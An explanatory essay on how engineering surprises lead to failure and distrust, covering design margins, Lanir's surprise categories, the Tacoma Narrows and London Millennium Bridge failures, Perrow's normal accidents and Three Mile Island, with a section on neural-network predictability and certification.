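# Unexpected behaviour in engineering: how surprises in structures and neural networks lead to failure and distrust

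## What counts as a surprise in engineering

In engineering, unexpected behaviour is anything a built system, such as a bridge, an aircraft or a computer system, does that the people responsible for it did not predict. Engineers take it seriously even when nobody gets hurt, because they judge safety by prediction. Before a bridge opens, they calculate how it will respond to traffic and wind, and they open it because they expect it to hold. If it then behaves differently, their calculation is in doubt, and so is every judgement based on it. The problem is old in civil engineering and aviation. It has become pressing again with neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, because their builders often cannot predict what they will do.

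### Predicting from a design model

Before something is built, an engineer predicts how it will behave using a design model, which consists of theory, calculations and assumptions. For a footbridge, the model might include the weights of the deck and a dense crowd, the stiffness of the steel and a theory of how beams bend. The engineer uses these to work out the load, which is the force the structure has to bear, and the capacity, which is the force at which it would give way. The safety margin is the amount by which the capacity exceeds the greatest expected load.

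Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the maker of a transport helicopter must work out the limit load, which is the largest load expected in service, and normally multiplies it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. A bracket expected to bear at most 10 kilonewtons in flight therefore has an ultimate load of 15. The structure must carry the limit load without bending permanently and the ultimate load without failing. The maker can prove that it meets the second requirement by applying the ultimate load for at least three seconds.

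The maker must also set the helicopter's maximum and minimum weight, its rotor speeds, its maximum forward speeds and the limits on its centre of gravity. Together these describe an operating range, the conditions under which the builders intend the machine to work and have evidence that it does. The Code of Federal Regulations requires makers of small aeroplanes to calculate loads for every critical combination of conditions up to the edge of that range, and to base the figures on physical principles. The range also needs a margin. Under the same rules, a small aeroplane must be free of flutter, a vibration that feeds on the airflow and can tear off a wing, at speeds within the range and "sufficiently beyond" it.

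Regulators generally don't accept a design calculation without a test unless there is evidence that the method works. A helicopter maker may rely on structural analysis without a load test only where experience with similar structures has shown the method to be reliable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required airliner manufacturers to check their load calculations against flight measurements unless they could show the methods to be reliable.

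A safety factor of 1.5 covers errors in quantities the model already contains, such as a gust stronger than the records suggested or a batch of weak metal. It protects only by luck against a force the designers left out. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed under aerodynamic forces that its designers had not considered.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Its programmers write a training procedure instead of rules such as "if the road bends left, turn the wheel left". The procedure gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Some networks learn from a score for good results instead of from right answers, but their weights are still set through repeated adjustment.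 After training, the network may steer well, but the reason is spread across millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose.

Developers then test the network on data they held back from training. *Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019) describes the main question as whether the model generalises, meaning that it works on data that was not used to develop it. Passing such a test supports a prediction, but a weaker one than beam theory supports, because it assumes that the future will resemble the data. When the two differ, for example because the patients are older or the camera is sharper, the literature calls this distribution shift. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza outbreaks from search terms, was not a neural network, but it is a well-known example of how trusting patterns in data can fail. It began in 2008 and at first improved on existing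 methods, but then it stopped working, and Google abandoned it as a stand-alone service in 2015.

This does not fit well with how regulators have approved machines until now. A conventional developer writes down requirements and shows that the product meets each one. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls that framework unsuitable for certifying systems whose behaviour comes from data. General-purpose models are even harder to certify because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, they have no single task and no specification to verify them against. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept the idea of an operating range and wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. But that domain is harder to declare than a helicopter's,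 which can be described by limits on quantities such as weight and speed. It is much less obvious which quantities describe the difference between one photograph of a road and another.

### Whose surprise?

*Surprise is inevitable* (Alderson, Darken and colleagues, 2022) treats a surprise as an event that contradicts expectation. More precisely, a surprise is an observation that contradicts what someone's model of a system led them to expect. The same event can therefore surprise one person and not another, because their models differ. A loud thump under the cabin floor may alarm a passenger but not the pilot, who expects it after lowering the landing gear.

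A disaster can surprise some people and not others. Alderson and colleagues note that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017 caught infrastructure managers unprepared, although such storms seemed inevitable to many experts. They also warn against giving the experts too much credit in hindsight, because committing to a course of action during an event takes more evidence than seems necessary afterwards.

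Any complicated system, including a trained network, involves at least two models, the builder's and the user's. Eisenberg and colleagues distinguish the modeller, who builds the system and puts assumptions into it, from the user, who acts on its output and often sees only a black box. A user's surprise may show only that the user had not read the manual. The builder's surprise is more serious because it is evidence against the design model, which every copy of the product shares. In either case, something needs correcting. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Surprise Theory* treats surprise as a signal that somebody holds a misconception and should find it.

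### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence failures, distinguished situational surprises from fundamental ones, which reveal much deeper misconceptions. Most later writers use this distinction, and Eisenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a lottery. Buying a ticket and losing is a normal event. Winning with a ticket is a situational surprise, because it is unlikely but everyone knows it sometimes happens. Winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise, because it means that the lottery does not work the way one thought.

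Lanir named four differences between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise is compatible with what people already believe about how the system works and fails, whereas a fundamental surprise refutes those beliefs. People can say in advance what to watch for only when the surprise is situational. A warning allows them to avert a situational surprise, but advance information about a fundamental surprise causes the surprise. Situational surprises seem easy to learn from, but fundamental ones are hard to learn from.

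The third of these is easiest to see in a real case. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) examines a large urban hospital that lost virtually all its computing shortly before midnight one Monday and did not get it back for 67 hours. The outage began when a network component failed. Staff replaced the part, but the system would not restart, because the failure had interacted with software modules left over from a "high availability computing" project that had been half-cancelled some years before. Nobody knew the modules were there. A second, unrelated hardware fault then delayed the repair. Once staff had found and fixed that, the system still would not start, because the same project had changed the permissions on the start-up files and no one in the IT department had the access needed to correct them.

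The hospital cancelled all elective procedures on the Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major operations, and sent at least 70 ambulance cases elsewhere. Laboratory tests and scans took four to six hours longer than usual from order to result. The direct cost was nearly $4 million. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed. The staff improvised well. They adapted a command structure they had rehearsed for hurricanes, tracked patients with armbands meant for mass-casualty incidents, and had the finance staff, who could not bill anyone, carry orders and results around the building by hand.

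Wears and Webb argue that the outage was a surprise of both kinds, and that neither reading is the only correct one. A broken component was consistent with what the hospital knew, since it had suffered a total IT failure 13 years earlier and had always been aware that it could happen again. But the permissions problem contradicted the IT staff's beliefs that they understood their own system and could maintain it, and that only sabotage could interfere with their privileged access to it. Both beliefs had been false for years without any visible effect.

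Lanir's third difference concerns the effect of a warning. If someone had told the IT department on Monday morning that a network component would fail that night, it could have fetched a spare. News that the department no longer controlled its own start-up files would have astonished the staff immediately. That warning would still have been useful, although the usual formula can mislead readers on this point, because the staff would have been far better off learning this while the system was running than in the middle of an outage. They had no reason to check who controlled the files. The people who had worked on the old project might have told them, so the surprise was fundamental only for those who believed the department still had control.

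The hospital's learning fitted the pattern in Lanir's fourth difference. Its reviews produced 104 separate lessons, most of them local and technical. The deeper lesson, that the organisation did not know what previous vendors and consultants had left inside its systems, stayed largely within IT, which tightened its rules on undocumented changes and resolved to expect further surprises. Wears and Webb found no cover-up. The lesson did not spread further because the full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge, by which time everyone had a simpler one, broken hardware; non-technical leaders found the permissions problem hard to grasp; and a new records system, due to go live in nine months, made the old one seem not worth understanding. Wears and Webb also ask whether the clinicians needed the deeper lesson at all. The clinicians probably did not, since a ward has to cope with an outage whatever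 caused it, but the senior leaders who decide what the hospital installs next are more likely to need it.

Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise is less sharp than it looks in the lottery example. Eisenberg and colleagues count Hurricane Ophelia as a fundamental surprise because in 2017 it headed for Ireland and went past the northern edge of the US forecasters' wind maps, which stopped at 60 degrees north. Forecasters issued a corrected map 12 hours later. They had to revise an assumption about where such storms go, but no physics, so one could reasonably call the surprise situational. How basic a belief must be before its refutation counts as fundamental is a matter of judgement. It is more useful to ask whether people can keep using their existing model after the event, perhaps with a number changed, or have to build a new one. Some disasters plainly require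 a new model, including what John Downer calls epistemic accidents, in which a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false.

### Failure, unreliability and the missing explanation

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it is meant to do, over a stated period and operating range. Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand whether it will succeed or fail on a given task. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which collects definitions for concerns raised by an international panel of experts, separates the two because a failure can be predictable. People often use "unpredictable" more loosely, for anything that breaks a lot or that nobody understands.

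*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a thought experiment in which six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how easily their failures can be predicted. The first system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and the second's depends on the fog. Predicting how the next two will perform requires knowing both. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern, if they follow any. Someone comparing only the averages would have no preference among the six, but a passenger would prefer the first two, because they could decide whether to get in by checking the map or looking out of the window.

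The terms "reliability" and "predictability" have no settled usage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability as one component of reliability, on the grounds that good average performance is of limited value to users who cannot anticipate failures. That is a fair point about what users need, but this definition makes it awkward to describe systems that seldom fail and give no clue when they will, and such systems cause much of the trouble.

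*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also distinguishes predictability, which is whether a system does what people expect, from explainability, which is whether people can understand why it does it. A system can have one without the other. If a delivery robot fails to arrive, an investigator may be able to reconstruct exactly why, even if nobody could have foreseen the failure before the robot set out.

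### Four test cases

When a fuse blows as designed, the lights go out and the householder, who was not expecting it, may be annoyed. The electrician is not surprised, because the design model includes a wire that melts above a certain current. A fuse that carries twice its rated current without blowing is alarming because it shows that the design model is false, even though the lights stay on and nothing appears to have gone wrong.

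Failures are a little harder to classify when a part fails at a known rate. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 pumps and knows from long experience that about 20 will fail each year. Nobody can predict which pump will fail next, so any single failure may be a situational surprise to the crew on shift, even though the yearly total should not be. If 60 failed, or if the usual 20 all failed in the same week, the operator would have to check whether the pumps share a cause of failure that was left out of the model. The same breakdown can therefore be expected for the fleet but unexpected for the individual pump, so it helps to know which of the two a prediction was about.

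A system can also succeed for unknown reasons. Holm (2019), in *In Defense of the Black Box*, asks what good an answer is when it is unclear why it is the answer. Suppose a network has identified faulty welds correctly for years, though no one knows how it does so. Its next correct answer would surprise nobody, but because its owners do not know what its success depends on, they cannot tell which change of lighting or steel would end it. Success can also be a surprise if the builders' theory implied that the system would not work, and it then gives them the same reason to revise the theory as a collapse would.

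The second of the six cars, the one that cannot cope with fog, fails often but predictably. Its average performance across all weathers is poor, but an owner who leaves it in the garage on foggy days can get good service from it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests deploying self-driving cars only in conditions where they are predictably safe. This approach works as long as the owner can see the fog before setting out and can stay at home.

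## Bridges that behaved outside their designers' theory

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, believed they knew which winds it could withstand. They treated wind as a steady sideways push and designed for a speed of 120 miles an hour. The bridge fell on 7 November 1940 in a wind of 42 miles an hour. The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so the deck was bearing about an eighth of the push its designers had allowed for. A different kind of force destroyed the bridge, and the margin against a steady push gave no protection from it.

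### A deck eight feet deep

In a suspension bridge, the roadway hangs from main cables strung between towers. When a heavy lorry drives on, the deck can sink beneath it only if the cables change shape. Cables that already carry a great weight resist this, much as a washing line full of wet sheets hardly moves when someone adds a sock. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed deflection theory, which quantified this effect, and Leon Moisseiff applied it to the Manhattan Bridge in New York. The theory implied that a long, heavy span gets most of its stiffness from its own weight and little from the stiffening truss, a deep lattice of steel along the deck.

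At Tacoma, the engineer Clark Eldridge had designed a deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep on a centre span of 2,800 feet, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. An article in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE puts the saving at more than $4 million on an $11 million design. The new deck's depth was 1/350 of its span, and its width was 1/72. Brady, a forensic engineer, gives its weight as under 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Moisseiff calculated that the deck could still carry traffic and withstand a steady wind, but he left out how moving air responds to a moving deck.

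### From galloping to twisting

Workers felt the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge heave while they were still building it, and the bridge became known as Galloping Gertie. The movement did not follow the strength of the wind, as it would have if the deck were only bending under a steady push. STRUCTURE reports waves with an amplitude of 48 inches in a breeze of 3 to 4 miles an hour, while at other times the bridge stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles an hour. Turbulence and traffic had no effect on the movement.

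The owners tried to stop the motion by tying the girders down, running sloping stays from the cables to the deck and fitting hydraulic dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. The stays slipped and the dampers had little effect. Burt Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, tested models in a wind tunnel and proposed curved shields to smooth the flow of air around the girders. The bridge authority approved the shields in early November 1940, too late to fit them. Despite the galloping, nobody thought the bridge unsafe, according to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*.

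On the last morning the deck rose and fell about 37 times a minute, in waves 3 feet from crest to trough, which Farquharson noted as abnormal. Around 10 o'clock the motion slowed to between 12 and 14 cycles a minute and became a twist, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions. A band that clamped the north cable to the deck at mid-span had slipped. Farquharson filmed the roadway as it rolled 45 degrees each way. Three people caught on the bridge crawled to safety. At about 11 o'clock some 600 feet of deck dropped into the water, and most of the remaining centre span followed ten minutes later.

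The federal government asked three leading engineers to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff concluded that the bridge "was well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" usually considered, including wind. Static forces hold steady or change slowly. The investigators added that a structure rigid enough for static forces may not be rigid enough for dynamic ones, which vary from moment to moment. They found no fault with the steel or the workmanship, and the calculations were correct by the standards of the profession. They also thought the agencies that financed the bridge were entitled to assume the design was adequate, given the consultants' reputation.

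### Why it was not resonance

Farquharson's film became a classroom illustration of resonance, in which the rhythm of an outside force matches the rhythm at which an object naturally swings, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* recounts that later authors have rejected this explanation, and that news of the rejection took time to reach physics teachers.

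A blunt object in the wind sheds vortices, or swirls of air, that push on it rhythmically, but these came too often to build up the deck's twisting the way a parent's timed pushes build up a swing's motion. Their frequency is roughly the wind speed divided by the object's depth, multiplied by a constant that STRUCTURE takes as 0.11 for this deck. The wind speed was 42 miles an hour, or 18.8 metres a second, and the girders were 2.44 metres deep, which gives about 0.85 vortices a second (the magazine rounds this to 1). The deck was twisting only about 0.2 times a second, roughly a quarter as often.

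The twisting was self-excited, meaning that the deck's own movement produced the force that kept it moving. As the deck tilts, it meets the wind at a different angle, and the force of the air on it changes. If the changed force pushes the deck further in the direction in which it is already turning, each cycle draws energy from the wind, even if the wind is perfectly steady. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare reduces this to one equation for the angle of twist θ:

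θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ′ and θ″ are the speed and acceleration of the twist, ω sets its natural frequency, b is the structure's own damping (its capacity to absorb motion), and a is the wind's contribution, which depends on the wind speed. The size of the swings varies as e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time. While a is smaller than b, any twist dies away. Once the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, the bridge has what engineers call negative damping, and even a slight twist grows exponentially until something limits it or breaks.

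Some of the sequence is still disputed. WSDOT says vortices helped start the twist, but according to the article in STRUCTURE, the twist produced the vortices. Engineers also disagree on whether the bridge changed from heaving to twisting because the band slipped or because the heaving had passed some energy threshold. In both accounts, the twist sustained itself once it had begun.

The Tacoma collapse was a fundamental surprise to the bridge designers of 1940 because it refuted their belief that wind mattered only as a sideways push. Their predecessors might have been less surprised. John Roebling, for example, had designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of suspension bridges that wind had wrecked, and argued that the profession had forgotten them. By the 1930s, according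 to WSDOT, the leading designers blamed the early failures on traffic and poor workmanship. Deflection theory was sound for the loads it covered, but designers had wrongly assumed that it covered every load that mattered. Engineers still use it, and now add an aerodynamic analysis.

### Walkers in place of wind

Sixty years after Tacoma, pedestrians made a London footbridge sway in a way its designers had not predicted, though this time nothing broke. The Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension bridge engineered by Arup, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith in Ingenia, describes how the deck began to sway sideways whenever a large crowd was walking, until people clung to the balustrades. The swaying died down when people stopped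 walking or the crowd thinned. The deck's vertical movement matched the design predictions. The bridge closed on 12 June.

Designers had, reasonably, paid little attention to sideways forces. A walker pushes left with one foot and right with the other, but Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) note in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that this push is about a tenth as strong as the downward one. In a crowd walking out of step, the left and right pushes also seemed bound to cancel out.

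Crowds had made bridges sway before. A German footbridge swayed in 1972, and the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional road bridge, swayed in 1975 when demonstrators walked across it. Belykh and colleagues count about 30 cases, some of them later than London's. But few practising bridge engineers knew of the early reports, and according to Ingenia none included a measurement of the force, so a designer who found them would have had no figure to use in calculations.

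### How many walkers it takes

Arup spent the summer of 2000 measuring it, first with people walking on moving platforms in laboratories and then with crowds on the bridge itself. The engineers found that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

F = kV

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, put k, the ratio of each person's sideways push to the deck's sideways speed, at 300 newton-seconds per metre. When the deck moves sideways at 10 centimetres a second, each person therefore adds a push of 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram object, in the direction the deck is already moving.

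The critical size of the crowd follows from comparing the energy that walkers put in with the energy that damping takes out. Suppose that a span sways in a smooth arc, with its ends still and its middle moving at speed V. Where the deck moves at only a fraction φ of that speed, a walker pushes with a force of kφV. Power is force times speed, so this walker supplies kφ²V². For N walkers the total is

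power in = μkNV²

where μ is the average value of φ². It comes to 0.5 for people spread evenly along a span that bends like half a sine wave.

Damping opposes the motion with a force that is also proportional to V. It depends on the span's effective mass M, its natural frequency f and its damping ratio c, which is the damping expressed as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent the span from swinging at all. The force is 4πcfMV, and therefore

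power out = 4πcfMV²

When the two are equal, V² cancels and leaves the limiting number of walkers:

N = 4πcfM / μk

Low and Burnton give this formula. Because of the cancellation, the threshold does not depend on how far the deck is swaying. Below the limiting number, damping removes energy faster than the walkers supply it, whether the sway is large or small. Above it, even a slight sway grows until people can no longer walk normally.

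For the north span, Belykh and colleagues use a mass of 113,000 kilograms and a frequency of 1.035 cycles a second. David Newland, a Cambridge engineer who advised the trust that funded the bridge, reports that the damping was typically 1% or less (*Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*). With c at 0.01, the formula's numerator is about 14,700 and its denominator is 150, so the limit is 98 people.

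The real span took longer to start swaying violently. In a test that Newland describes, Arup had people walk back and forth at a pace that matched the span's sway and gradually added more walkers. The movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. Then it grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test.

Delay may explain part of the gap. Low and Burnton observed that the instability did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if people's steps stayed random until something, perhaps a gust, set the deck moving. The sway also grows slowly near the threshold. On the figures above, 110 walkers would double it every 90 seconds, and 166 would double it every 15 seconds. But delay can hardly explain 68 extra walkers. If one person joined every ten seconds, the count would take more than 11 minutes to rise from 98 to 166, long enough for the sway to show.

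More probably, one of the inputs is wrong for this span. The formula gives 166 if k is about 177 instead of 300, or if the damping is 1.7% instead of 1%. Either is plausible. Low and Burnton offered 300 as a provisional figure for all frequencies below 1.3 cycles a second, and Arup had obtained its k by averaging measurements from a deck that was already moving, so the value for a nearly motionless deck could well be lower. Low and Burnton also warn that textbook damping values for steel footbridges are unreliable, and Belykh and colleagues used about 2% in their simulations, which would raise the limit to 195. This uncertainty would matter more on a bridge designed for 150 people than on the north span, which could hold perhaps 700, far more than any of these limits.

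### Why small crowds gave little hint

Each walker cancels the same small amount of damping, so with half the critical number on the span, half the damping remains and the deck still comes to rest. If the threshold is 166 walkers and the empty span has 1% damping, a sway takes about 11 seconds to halve on the empty span, 21 seconds with 83 people walking, and nearly two minutes with 150. Someone who pushed the deck and timed how long it took to settle could have detected that the crowd was nearing the limit. With 150 people walking, a pedestrian would have noticed only that the bridge hardly moved, although 16 more people would have made it unusable.

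A bridge's good behaviour under moderate crowds was therefore very weak evidence of how it would behave under a large one, as Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith pointed out. A deliberate trial did not necessarily help either. Before the Passerelle Solférino opened in Paris in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. Henry Petroski, an American engineer and historian of engineering failure, recalls in American Scientist (2004) that the bridge still swayed on its opening day and closed that day.

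By the formula, the north span would need damping of about 7% to keep 700 walkers below the limit, and more at lower frequencies. Stiffening the bridge enough to avoid the problem would have taken a great deal of extra structure, so Arup aimed for damping of 15% to 20% in the sideways modes. It installed 37 fluid dampers and more than 50 tuned masses, which are weights on springs that absorb a particular vibration. In January 2002, a crowd of 2,000 walked across three times at different speeds. Newland reports that the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit, and the bridge reopened the next month.

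### Do the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup had a formula that worked and an explanation for the swaying. In its account, some footsteps coincide by chance and nudge the deck, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the sway, and their pushes add up because they are now in step. The London bridge became a standard example of synchronisation, the process by which fireflies come to flash together. Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, disagreed within four days of the opening. He thought that people trying to keep their balance would make the swaying worse even if they weren't walking in step, as happens when several people stand up at once in a small boat.

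Belykh and colleagues have since made a detailed case for a version of Josephson's view. If two people put down opposite feet at the same instant, one pushes the deck left and the other right with equal force. If the deck slides left during the step, it carries both feet with it. The leg pushing left then leans further and pushes harder, while the leg pushing right comes closer to vertical and pushes less. The two forces no longer cancel, and the net force acts in the direction of the deck's motion. Walkers who ignore each other's rhythm can therefore supply negative damping on average.

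To find out whether the swaying or the synchronisation comes first, they simulated up to 275 people stepping onto a bridge one at a time. They used three models of walking. In one, people could not change the timing of their steps, in another they could adjust it a little, and in the third they had a strong tendency to step in time with the deck. In all three, the large swaying began when the total damping fell below zero, and walkers who could synchronise did so afterwards. An earlier study, *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), had used the third model, found roughly the right critical number of walkers and, with reservations, supported the older explanation. But it had simulated crowds of fixed size, which makes the order of events hard to see.

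Limited evidence from real bridges supports the same conclusion. The most definitive study in the paper's review of known cases estimated that only 20% of the crowd was walking in time with the deck. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The famous film from London shows people's heads and shoulders swaying together, but this would happen on a swaying deck even if their steps were not synchronised. The simulation is weaker evidence because its results varied widely with how people place their feet to keep their balance, which experiments have not settled. At some frequencies, the simulated walkers steadied the bridge.

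Arup's formula still holds under the newer explanation, because k was measured and the energy balance is the same whatever produces the force. The explanation matters when an engineer goes beyond the measurements. Under the older one, a bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second should be safe without dampers, since nobody would slow to less than half a normal pace to match it. If negative damping begins before walkers match the bridge, that bridge is at risk too. Arup's tests had found no lower limit to the frequencies affected, which already fitted poorly with the idea that walkers must match the bridge first.

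### Success and the thirty-year pattern

The bridges at Tacoma and in London were both of types with good records, but each was disturbed by a force that designers had until then been able to ignore: wind at Tacoma and pedestrians' footsteps in London. Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued in 1977 that major bridge failures tend to happen this way. They examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series in which an established design had failed through what they called "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

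| Failure | Year | Type of bridge | What the designers had neglected or underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Iron girders with ties | Sideways buckling and twisting of the girders |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | The force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of members under compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Wind acting on a moving deck |
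| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with small distortions and stresses from welding |

In their account, the first engineers to use a design know why it works and leave a large safety margin. Later engineers inherit the method without the reasons. They make each bridge longer or lighter than the last, and every success seems to justify the next step, until something secondary in the small bridges becomes decisive in a large one. Geometry alone can cause this. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight rises eightfold but the area of steel carrying that weight rises only fourfold, so the stress doubles. The official who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its form of construction, but according to a historian whom Petroski quotes, he virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be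 standing up well.

The gaps between the failures are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If such failures came at random, once every 31 years on average, and the list had been fixed before anyone looked at the dates, four gaps this even would turn up less than once in 10,000 tries. But Sibly and Walker chose a handful of prominent collapses from a much larger set. A different idea of prominence would give a different series, which might include the suspension bridge at Angers in France, whose fall in 1850 killed 226 soldiers, or the Niagara-Clifton Bridge, which came down in 1889. Sibly and Walker wondered whether one generation of engineers might take 30 years to lose touch with the next, but Brady quotes them as offering the interval only as "a point for discussion".

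In 1993 Petroski suggested that another major failure might be due around 2000, and that the most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. He had good reason to suspect this type, since spans were growing quickly and cables were vibrating in wind and rain in ways nobody had expected. In American Scientist in 2004, he acknowledged that no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically, and proposed that the swaying footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled the prediction instead. Two years later, writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction, he allowed that the real failure might be late, and gave about 2030 as the next date.

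The forecast was wrong about the type of bridge, and it came true only if a temporary closure counts as a major failure. If the type, severity and date can vary that much, a matching case could be found in almost any decade. Engineers may have prevented a collapse by fitting dampers to the vibrating cables, but if so, the pattern stops holding as soon as people respond to early problems, and it cannot be used to predict a date.

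Sibly and Walker's explanation is more persuasive than the interval, but it fits some cases better than others. It fits Tacoma closely. It fits the Tay Bridge less well, because none of that bridge's spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to. Its designer had assumed a wind force that may have been only a fifth of the real one, and the head of the inquiry also blamed bad construction and maintenance. The Millennium Bridge fits in part, because its designers overlooked a sideways effect that had seldom mattered before, but that effect can occur without a long span. In *The London Millennium Footbridge*, Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) concluded that enough walkers could set off the same motion on any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles a second, and Low and Burnton mention short footbridges on which it had happened.

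A list of collapses also cannot show how dangerous it is to extend a design, because it leaves out the extensions that worked. The engineers who introduced cable-stayed bridges after the Second World War intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by 2006 engineers were designing them with spans of more than 3,000 feet.

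## Accidents that could not have been foreseen

Designers who knew the history of suspension bridges might have suspected that wind would endanger the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer argue that some other accidents are impossible to foresee, however careful people are. Perrow attributes them to small faults, which can combine in more ways than anyone can list, while Downer attributes them to engineering beliefs that are false despite having passed every reasonable test.

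### Small faults in large numbers

Perrow developed his theory after writing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory starts from the fact that every large plant runs with a few faults, such as a stuck valve, a blown fuse or a tag hanging in front of a lamp. Engineers cannot eliminate such faults, so they design the plant to tolerate each one. But they cannot check every combination, and Perrow argues that in some systems a disastrous combination will eventually occur. He calls the result a normal accident because it is inevitable, even if it is rare.

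Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in unfamiliar or unexpected ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, and people have little opportunity to step in. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, illustrates the difference with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in many ways, but the physics department can carry on if the sociology department collapses. An assembly line is tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts everything, but it is not complex, because each station affects the next in a plain sequence. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so events can combine in ways that nobody listed, and operators have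 too little time to work out what is happening.

Suppose that a plant's small faults could combine into a disaster in a billion different ways, each independent of the others and each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. An engineer would be right to ignore any one of them, yet the chance that at least one will happen that year is about 63%. If there were only a million such ways, the chance would be one in a thousand. The strength of Perrow's argument therefore depends on how many dangerous combinations a system contains, and its designers cannot count them.

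### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97% power while a crew cleared a blockage in the equipment that purifies its feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that operate the equipment's valves. The valves closed, and the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor by boiling feedwater, so when the supply stopped, the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose.

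At first the automatic systems worked. A relief valve opened to release excess pressure, and within about eight seconds control rods had stopped the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay went on producing about 6% of the earlier heat, enough to damage the core if nothing removed it. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed. Two lights on the control panel showed this. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

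The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light on the panel showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

The operators' training then misled them. They judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it, and their instructors had taught them never to let that tank fill completely. As water escaped, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators therefore cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms were sounding, and the printer that recorded them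 fell more than an hour and a half behind. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, but by then the top of the core was out of the water, and parts of it may later have passed 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

The commission also found evidence that weakens Three Mile Island as an example of a normal accident. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection pumps. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full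 power could well have damaged the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do. A 1974 government risk study had also implied that an accident like Three Mile Island was due, given the number of years American reactors had been running.

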